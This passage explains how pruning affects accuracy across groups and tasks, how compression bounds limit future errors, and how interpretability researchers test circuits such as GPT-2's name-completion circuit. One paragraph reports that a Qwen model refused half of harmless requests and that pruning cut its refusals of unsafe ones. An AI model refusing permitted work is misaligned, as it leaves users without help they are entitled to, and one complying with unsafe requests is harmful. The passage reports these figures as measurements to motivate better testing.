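False positives rose by 0.46 percentage points for men and 0.26 for women, and remained much rarer for men. Missed blonds rose by 5.3 points for men and 7.7 for women. Total errors grew by almost the same proportion in both groups, about 24.5 per cent. The headline figure is therefore correct but, on its own, misleading about who was harmed. Age made a clearer difference among men. Total errors rose by 49 per cent for older men, from 2.50 to 3.73 per cent of photographs, and by only 8 per cent for young men.

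Hooker and colleagues link the rise in men's false positives to the small number of blond men in the training set, who appear in 0.85 per cent of the photographs, compared with 14 per cent for blond women. The shortage doesn't clearly explain the rise, because a false positive here is a non-blond man labelled blond, and the dataset has plenty of non-blond men. It better explains why even the unpruned network missed nearly two thirds of blond men.

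Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, give a more general account. Let $\theta$ be the weights before pruning and $\bar\theta$ the weights after it. For group $a$, the increase in average loss is at most about

$$\|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\| \;+\; \tfrac12\,\lambda_a\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss with respect to the weights, and $\lambda_a$ is the largest curvature of that loss. The distance $\|\bar\theta-\theta\|$ is the same for everyone, so any difference between groups has to come from $g_a$ and $\lambda_a$.

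Small groups tend to have large gradients because of how training ends. It stops near a point where the gradient over the whole dataset is zero. With two groups that make up shares $w_a$ and $w_b$ of the data, this means

$$w_a\,g_a + w_b\,g_b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\|g_b\|}{\|g_a\|} = \frac{w_a}{w_b}$$

If group $a$ is 90 per cent of the data and group $b$ is 10 per cent, $b$'s gradient is nine times as large as $a$'s, so the same change to the weights can hurt $b$ more. Curvature tends to be greater for groups with many examples near the boundary between two answers, where a slight change is enough to cause an error.

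In Tran and colleagues' experiments on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, accuracy for the largest ethnic group (42 per cent of the data) held steady or rose as they removed more weights, while accuracy for the smallest group (7 per cent) dropped sharply. The formula gives only an approximate upper limit and works best for small changes, so it can't prove that a particular group will lose accuracy at 95 per cent sparsity. It does give reason to first check small groups and groups on which the original network was already unsure.

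### Removing layers from language models

Engineers can prune language models more crudely by deleting whole layers. The model still runs because each layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. A common method deletes the layers whose output differs least from their input.

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight layers from Mistral-7B without retraining it. The layers were either all attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, or all MLP layers, which process each token separately.

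| | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.1 billion | 6.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Five multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five text-generation tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Without the MLP layers, the model kept 93 per cent of its multiple-choice score and could not solve a single mathematics problem.

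He and colleagues propose several reasons. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities of a few options, such as the letters A to D, at a single step. The ranking of those options can stay the same even when the probabilities of other tokens have shifted a lot. A model writing an answer chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. If every token had an independent 1 per cent chance of spoiling the answer, only 13 per cent of 200-token answers would be unspoiled. In their measurements, the pruned model was close to the original at the first token and much further from it afterwards.

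They also emphasise softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, because it magnifies small differences between scores. This explanation is weaker because softmax never changes which token has the highest score, so it cannot affect a model that always picks the top token. It matters when the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities.

Removing layers can damage a model's arithmetic as well as its ability to write a long answer without accumulating errors. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked three models for one-digit answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which are too short for errors to build up. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy from 72.5 to 29 per cent.

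### What retraining brings back

Shrestha and colleagues tried to repair the pruned models by retraining them on answers generated by the original models. Average accuracy on the one-digit sums recovered to only 51.1 per cent. One Llama model regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4 per cent on tests that required writing text or code. Retraining specifically on GSM8K's practice problems raised Llama's score on that test from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, far below the original 79.3. Shrestha and colleagues used modest computing power and do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

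Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested four small models after removing between an eighth and a quarter of their layers. Mathematics and function calling, which means producing correctly formed commands for other software, fell to at most 7 per cent of their original scores. Knowledge seemed to survive much better. Llama, for example, kept 76 per cent of its MMLU score. But its original score was only 32 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25, so the pruned model, at about 24 per cent, was no better than chance. Dhoka and colleagues correct for this with

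$$\frac{\text{score after} - \text{chance}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance}}$$

which gives −0.05 for Llama's knowledge instead of 0.76.

After the longest retraining tested, the models had regained 62 to 98 per cent of their function-calling scores but only 29 to 58 per cent of their mathematics scores. The retraining data closely resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks could be worse.

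Pruning also made the models refuse fewer unsafe requests. The original models refused 66 to 97 per cent of them, and the pruned ones 29 to 51 per cent. Retraining did not always reverse this, and a combined score could hide the drop. The original Qwen model refused 97 per cent of unsafe requests and 51 per cent of harmless ones. After pruning and one kind of retraining, it refused 50 per cent of unsafe requests and 6 per cent of harmless ones. A score that averages the share of unsafe requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered barely changed, from 73 to 72 per cent.

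### Removing experts

Some language models contain many small subnetworks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 8 of 256 in each layer. The computer still has to store every expert, so engineers would like to delete some.

An expert's output can be small and still hard to replace. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, give an example with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are 8, 3 and 10, with an average of 7. Deleting the 3 changes the average most, to 9, while deleting the 8 changes it only to 6.5. Their method therefore estimates how much removing each expert would change the combined output, allowing for the replacement the router would choose.

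Qwen3.6 averaged 62.1 on nine tests after a quarter of its experts were removed without retraining, compared with 61.6 for the full model. The tests included competition mathematics and programming, so deleting experts did far less damage to written answers than deleting layers did in the other studies. Although the average rose slightly, the score for graduate-level knowledge fell from 62.8 to 57.8. With half the experts removed, the nine-test average fell to 58.7. In a separate programming experiment with that version, 25.8 per cent of answers reached the length limit, up from 16.0 per cent. Song and Zheng call for independent safety tests before anyone deploys such a model.

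### Which tests to repeat

A pruned network computes a different function from the original, so an engineer should test it as a new network. Its accuracy on fresh test items supports the same conclusion as it would for any other network. But if the engineer used a test set to decide how much to prune, the final score has to come from items outside that set.

Comparing the pruned network directly with the original takes little work because it requires no labels. The engineer can run both networks on recent inputs, count the disagreements and have people examine a sample of them. The engineer also needs to repeat the tests on noisy or shifted data and measure accuracy by group again, reporting actual error rates as well as relative changes. A language model that will write text, do calculations or operate software needs to be tested on those tasks, because multiple-choice scores are a poor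 substitute. Refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of harmless ones need to be counted separately.

Attacks and certification also have to be rerun on the pruned network, because the earlier results apply only to the original. Studies that Liebenwein and colleagues cite disagree on whether pruning makes networks more or less vulnerable to attack, so the pruned network's robust accuracy can't be inferred from the original's.

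A pruned network may well inherit the original's flaws. Liebenwein and colleagues kept only the 10% of each picture's pixels that mattered most to an unpruned network's classification. The network's pruned copies could still classify the pictures confidently, but a separately trained network of the same design could not. If the original relies on a spurious cue, a pruned copy with the same accuracy probably does too.

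Pruning a network without losing accuracy mainly shows that a sparser network can achieve the same score. Because the sparser network has a shorter description, mathematicians can use it to derive limits on future errors. To find out what the removed weights did in the original network, researchers have to switch off parts of that network without retraining it and see which behaviour changes.

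## What compressibility says about future errors

If a network has a short description, mathematicians can put a limit on its future errors using only its training examples. A bad network can fit many examples by luck, but this is likely only if training could have produced any of a huge number of networks, and relatively few networks have short descriptions.

Suppose a program is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. Its chance of getting 1,000 independent examples right is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $2\times10^{-46}$. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible program descriptions of 100 bits. Even if all of them were wrong on at least 10 per cent of inputs, the chance that any would fit all 1,000 examples would be below $10^{-15}$. With 200 bits there are about $10^{60}$ descriptions, and this argument no longer rules out a lucky fit.

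### Counting the descriptions

The general bound allows for some training errors. Let $R(h)$ be the true error rate of the network with description $h$, and $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on $m$ independent training examples. If someone had chosen $h$ before seeing the examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality would give

$$\Pr\big[R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + t\big] \le e^{-2mt^2}$$

Training chooses $h$ after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every description that training might have chosen. There are $2^K$ descriptions of $K$ bits. The chance that at least one of them is misleading by $t$ or more is at most the sum of their separate chances, $2^K e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

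$$K\ln 2 - 2mt^2 = \ln\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

So, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives essentially this bound and cites Langford and Seeger (2001) for it. The description's length need not be known in advance. If no complete description is the beginning of another, each description of length $K$ can be assigned a fraction $2^{-K}$ of the failure probability, and these fractions add up to at most 1.

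With $K = 10{,}000$, $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is about 6,931 + 3, and the square root is 0.059. A network with a training error of 4 per cent would therefore have a true error of at most 9.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

A network with 25 million weights stored as 32-bit numbers takes 800 million bits to describe, which makes the added square-root term about 16.7, or 1,670 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, the bound gives no information about how accurate the network is, and it isn't evidence that the network is bad. Bringing the added term below 100 points with the same million examples would require a description of fewer than 2.9 million bits, roughly one bit for every nine weights.

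### What the bound requires

The coding scheme has to be fixed before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise an engineer could train a network, invent a code in which "1" stands for that network, and claim that $K = 1$. Anything chosen beforehand adds no bits to $K$. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) suggests fixing the random starting weights in advance and encoding only the change training makes to them. Choices made after seeing the data must be encoded, so picking the best of 64 settings adds six bits.

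The examples must also be independent draws from the source that will supply future inputs. A million video frames from ten journeys don't count as a million independent examples.

The bound covers the network that the short description reproduces, which is usually a compressed version of the one the engineer trained. Arora and colleagues point out that their method proves nothing about the original unless someone shows that the two networks behave similarly on all inputs, not just the training examples. Measuring how often the two disagree on a fresh sample can provide a weaker link. If they disagree on at most 2 per cent of future inputs, the original's error rate is at most 2 percentage points higher than the compressed version's. A theorem in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) similarly adds a measured loss gap and further allowances to the bound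 for a simpler surrogate.

### Bounds for image classifiers

Arora and colleagues studied VGG-19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They found that noise added at one layer shrank as it passed through later layers, so those layers could be described more coarsely. They estimated that one layer with 2.36 million weights had an effective size of about 23,000. But their estimate for an earlier layer with 590,000 weights was 3.5 million, more than its actual size and far more than the 50,000 training images. The estimates also left out constants and factors such as depth. They improved greatly on earlier theory but did not give a usable limit on the error rate.

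In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained the first such limit for ImageNet that was better than guessing. They pruned two thirds of the weights from MobileNet, a small network, and encoded the rest using a short list of allowed values. The result took 452 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). The network also worked with random noise added to its weights, so some of the information in their exact values was unnecessary, and discounting it cut the effective size to 350 KiB.

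The network classified 65 per cent of its 1.2 million training images correctly. The formula above would put its true error below 126 per cent, which is useless. Zhou and colleagues used a tighter formula from the same family, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, and got an upper limit of 96.5 per cent, which applies to the version with noisy weights. The pruned network's error on validation images was about 40 per cent, so the bound was valid but very loose.

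Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks further by restricting training. They trained a list of numbers much shorter than the list of weights, and used a fixed random matrix to convert it into changes to all the weights. The table below gives upper bounds on the error rate.

| Data | Error from guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Same method, starting from a network trained on part of the data |
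|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The compressed ImageNet network takes up about 46 KB. The bound on its future error is its training error plus a penalty for size, which here is at most about 33 points. A bound above 90 per cent therefore means that the compressed network got most of its training images wrong. Compressing a network reduces the penalty but can increase the training error, so the best bound is a compromise between the two.

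The last column looks much better because it relies on ordinary held-out testing. The method trained the starting network on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues explain that little or no learning took place on the remaining examples, so they served as a validation set.

### Bounds for language models

Words in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document in a language model's training text, rather than each word, as an independent example. They measured loss in bits per token, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so they mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction to prevent this.

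For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its measured validation loss was 10.53. An ordinary GPT-2 had a much lower validation loss, 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, far worse than guessing. The bound was therefore informative only for the compressed model, which wrote ungrammatical text too often to be useful. The bound on that model's error in choosing the next token was 96.41 per cent.

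Counting tokens instead of documents makes $m$ much larger. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a theorem that allows each token to depend on those before it. Its bounds are better than random guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which was compressed only by rounding its weights to between 2 and 4 bits. At 2 bits each, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. With the 1.2 trillion tokens in the paper's dataset, the square root is about 0.20, which the theorem multiplies by the range of the loss.

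This larger sample supports a narrower claim. The theorem applies only to how well the model would predict if the next token in each context from the data were drawn again. It does not cover new contexts, such as those users supply.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound on the same quantity by taking into account how much the loss varies. Let $C$ be roughly the model's description length in bits, times $\ln 2$, divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most about

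$$C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt2)\sqrt{C}$$

plus any loss caused by rounding the weights. $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate a gap of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing would give about 11.

The best bounds so far for models with billions of weights come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, published in July 2026. They describe a model by recording how to repeat its training, instead of listing its weights:

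1. The model being described, called the student, generates numbered batches of possible training data from a known random seed.
2. A teacher model, which has trained on real data, selects a batch by a rule that makes the selections follow the teacher's own probabilities.
3. The code records the number of the selected batch, and the student trains on it.

Anyone with the seed, the student's starting weights and the recorded numbers can repeat these steps and recover the student exactly. Recording a selection takes few bits when the teacher and student nearly agree. The total came to about 1 bit per weight for models with 20 training tokens per weight. With this total, $\Sigma = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula above gives a gap of about 0.7 nats.

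The resulting bound was better than one for a hypothetical 4-bit model that lost no accuracy in rounding, and it improved as models grew. At the same loss, larger models also needed fewer bits in total. The guarantee covers only the student, so a company that wanted it for an existing model would have to train a student from that model and deploy the student instead.

### Does tolerance to pruning predict accuracy?

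Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a statistical pattern, which proves nothing about an individual network. They removed the smallest weights from trained networks, without retraining, until the training loss had risen by 10 per cent. They define a network's prunability as the smallest share of its weights it can keep within this limit, so a lower number means the network tolerates more pruning.

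They trained 324 CIFAR-10 networks with different widths, depths and training settings, then compared prunability with the gap between training and test error. They also measured how much random noise they could add to each network's weights before the training loss rose by the same 10 per cent. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation for both measures, which is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance.

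| Measure | All networks | Only dropout varied | Average over five settings, varied one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance to pruning | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Tolerance to random weight changes | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Speed of training | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Distance of examples from decision boundaries | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that ranking networks by pruning tolerance put about 82 per cent of pairs in the correct order, against 71 per cent for random weight changes. But this advantage depends heavily on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Averaged over the other four settings, the correlations are about 0.10 for pruning and 0.12 for random changes. Dropout could plausibly make a network both more accurate on new data and easier to prune, without either causing the other. Kuhn and colleagues' test for a causal link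 also gave only weak support.

In one experiment, random changes of the same size to the same weights usually raised the training loss less than pruning did, yet pruning sometimes improved the test loss. In another, the test loss of networks trained on CIFAR-100 fell, rose and fell again as the networks were made wider. Tolerance of pruning correlated with test loss more strongly than tolerance of random changes did (0.36 versus 0.14), but its correlation with test error was only 0.13.

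An engineer could use pruning tolerance as one clue when comparing similar networks, but no level of tolerance shows that a network has learned something general. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on images with completely random labels, where there was nothing general to learn, and could still remove half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy. Differences appeared only with heavier pruning, when networks trained with a larger share of random labels lost accuracy faster.

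### Why a test set usually gives a tighter limit

When an engineer tests a finished network on fresh examples, there is only one candidate, and the examples had no part in choosing it. The term $K\ln 2$ disappears, leaving

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 test examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.2 points. A test would need only 432 examples to match the 5.9-point margin that the compression bound gave for a 10,000-bit network trained on a million examples. The test also applies directly to the network the engineer plans to use. An engineer who can collect a few hundred independent, correctly labelled examples will therefore usually learn more about future errors from a test than from the compression bound.

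The compression bound can help when there are too few labeled examples to set any aside for testing. It holds for all descriptions at once, so an engineer can compare any number of compressed networks on the training data and keep the one with the best bound. Choosing a network by its test score, in contrast, inflates that score.

Theorists value the bound mainly because it helps explain why a network with more weights than training examples can work on new inputs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a model can be flexible enough to fit almost anything and still generalise if it favours simple solutions. A 2022 study by Lotfi and colleagues supports this. When they shuffled CIFAR-10's labels, the networks that fitted the shuffled labels no longer compressed well, and every bound rose to 100 per cent.

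A simple solution may not be the intended one. The corner rule for telling stars from moons takes about 100 characters, or 800 bits. If it fitted a million independent training pictures, the bound on its error for new pictures from the same source would be below 1.7 per cent, even though the rule does not use shape.

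## Explaining the computation inside the network

Anyone who reads the program sees at once that the corner rule ignores shape, but neither a test score nor a compression bound can reveal this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read a neural network in a similar way. They use its weights and internal values to work out what procedure it follows.

Each unit in a network produces a number, its activation, for every input. Researchers first look for features, the properties of the input that activations represent, such as "this name has appeared before". They then look for the circuit that uses those features to produce a particular behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes its earlier research as following these two steps.

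### Switching parts off and swapping their values

A unit may be active whenever a name is repeated and still have no effect on the output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the unit's activation and checking whether the output changes. An ablation switches off an internal component or replaces its output with another value. Researchers don't retrain the network after an ablation, whereas engineers usually do after pruning, so the remaining weights cannot adjust to the change.

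The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a unit outputs 6 if a name is repeated and 4 if not, and a later unit subtracts 5 from that number, giving 1 or −1. Setting the earlier unit to zero makes the later one output −5, which never happens in normal use. Any damage could then come from the unusual value rather than the lost information. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. If half of those inputs repeat a name, the average is 5 and the later unit outputs 0. This removes whatever differs between the inputs and keeps what they have in common.

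Activation patching replaces a component's output with the same component's output on a different input. Suppose researchers take a component's output from a sentence with a repeated name and insert it while the network processes a sentence without one. If the network then behaves as though a name were repeated, the component's output carries information about the repetition, and later parts of the network use it. Researchers call the method resample ablation when they draw the other input at random.

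### How GPT-2 completes a sentence

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

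They measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. After softmax, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher than the other in 99.3 per cent of sentences. GPT-2 is less reliable than that suggests, because other words compete with both names, and the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 per cent, probably because it requires the right name to beat every other word.

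GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in the text, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point and copies information from those with high weights. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of the 144 heads together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining name.

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
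| Induction | At the second "John", uses that record to mark the name as repeated |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and marks the name as repeated |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", uses those marks to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Does a name mover's job if the name movers are switched off |
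| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with a method they call path patching:

1. Write a matching sentence with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated.
2. Run the model on both sentences and record every head's output.
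3. Run it again on the original sentence. For one head, substitute the output from the matching sentence, but only where it feeds directly into a chosen later part of the model.
4. Measure how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" changes.
5. Repeat for every head, then choose the important heads as the new target and look for what feeds into them.

When the researchers patched each head's direct path to the model's final output, the right name's lead fell sharply for three heads and rose for two. The three heads gave an average of 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

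Four earlier heads determined where the name movers attended, and those four depended on the heads that detect repetition. The signal from the four heads to the name movers mostly encodes a position rather than a name. Wang and colleagues measured how far the lead dropped when they patched the four heads themselves. Patching in a signal with the wrong position for the first "John" caused a drop at least 88 per cent as large, while a signal with the right position but a different name caused one less than 8 per cent as large.

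The account covers only attention heads, although GPT-2 also has an MLP in every layer. Removing any one of the MLPs after the first layer does little harm, but the model cannot do the task with all of them removed. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for later work.

### When removing a part changes nothing

When Wang and colleagues then switched off all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspect that training with dropout enabled the model to work without any particular head.

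An OR gate shows why this kind of redundancy is a problem for ablation. The gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, two ReLUs can compute it:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

Suppose both inputs are active, so $a = b = 1$, and a researcher ablates them by setting them to zero.

| Ablated | Calculation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
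| Nothing | 2 − 1 | 1 | |
| $a$ | 1 − 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 − 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 − 0 | 0 | −1 |

If both inputs to an OR gate are active, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Someone who ablated the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output. If both inputs to an AND gate are active, removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. The results also depend on the example, since removing $a$ from the OR gate does change the output when $a=1$ and $b=0$.

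Keeping only part of the circuit is misleading for the same reason. When both inputs are active, a proposed circuit containing only $a$ or only $b$ gives the right output, so either one would look like a full explanation.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues therefore scored their circuit in three ways. Let $F(N)$ be the average lead of the right name in the whole network, and $F(C)$ the average lead when everything outside circuit $C$ has been mean-ablated. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation's behaviour matches that of the network it explains, and they measured it by the gap

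$$|F(N) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original lead of 3.56.

Completeness requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every set $K$ of parts from the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(N\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without $K$". This test exposes the false explanation of the OR gate. If $C$ contains only $a$ and $K$ is also $a$, the circuit is empty and outputs 0, while the gate still outputs 1 because of $b$.

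Nobody could check every set, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The differences were small when the researchers removed heads at random or one kind at a time. But when they built up the set of removed heads, $K$, step by step to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead. The sets found this way usually mixed several kinds of head, and the researchers could not explain them.

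Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each part $v$ there should be some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ important:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

In the OR gate, removing $b$ first shows that $a$ matters. Every part of the GPT-2 circuit passed, but some changed the lead by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but removing components at random easily showed that it was incomplete. An explanation can therefore score well on faithfulness even if it omits part of how the network works.

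### What the circuit adds to a test score

A behavioural test shows that GPT-2 usually prefers the right name. The patching experiments add causal evidence about how that preference arises, because the researchers changed one internal component at a time while keeping the sentence the same. The evidence applies to sentences like the ones they studied.

It also led Wang and colleagues to predict that if GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers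 acknowledge that someone could have found these failures without knowing the circuit.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, but the network is correct only if it meets a specification. A reasonable specification here is that the drink goes to someone other than the giver. The rule "output the name that appears once" agrees with this specification on every sentence from the original templates, but gives no answer when both names appear twice. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that used this rule would describe a faulty method.

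To show that a network is correct, an engineer has to compare the method described in the explanation with the specification. If the engineer can also bound how far the explanation departs from the network, the comparison can become a proof. Researchers have shown this for small networks that pick the largest of several numbers.

### Testing published circuits

A faithfulness gap is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), make this point about the name-completion circuit, for which they cite a gap of 0.2. They designed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models:

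- **Name completion** is the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" and "John".
- **Greater-than**, also in GPT-2, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
- **Induction** continues a repeated sequence, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- **Docstring** predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

The compiled circuits behaved as the tests expected. The trained ones did worse on the three strictest tests.

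| Test | Requirement | Trained circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random item, the circuit and the whole network are about equally likely to score higher | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's scores are unrelated to the original scores | Induction |
| Minimality | No connection matters as little as one added at random | Induction, docstring |

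Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that Shi and colleagues detected no violation, and they did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The failures are more informative because they show that about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

The two GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. However, some results depended on the type of ablation. Removing the name-completion circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed values were replaced with values from altered sentences, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit's quality cannot be judged only by the damage from removing it.

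Average scores can also hide sentences on which the explanation fails. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for these in three of the same circuits. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 altered inputs, which supplied the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs they calculated the divergence

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

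where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token $v$. It is zero if the two agree exactly.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Exceeded by 1 per cent of pairs | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name completion | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

In the ten worst cases for the greater-than task, the circuit and the model still agreed on the most likely token. On name completion, the circuit failed worst when the object was a kiss or a necklace, so parts outside the circuit may matter in romantic contexts. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one altered input containing a variable called "file". The circuit predicted "file" in those cases even though the real input did not contain it.

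This test was harder than the one the name-completion circuit had passed, because the altered sentences could have a different object and place as well as different names. Some of the divergence therefore comes from information the circuit was never meant to supply. But the failures occurred on ordinary sentences from the task. The worst case could also be higher than the highest divergence in a sample, and the list of objects had only eight entries.

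### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect match may not identify the network's method. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler gates can do this, including

$$(a \text{ OR } b)\ \text{AND NOT}\ (a \text{ AND } b)$$

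$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b)\ \text{OR}\ (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit within it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

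They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose activations could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those activations with values from other inputs and checked that the network's output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

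As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, perhaps because each gate had fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

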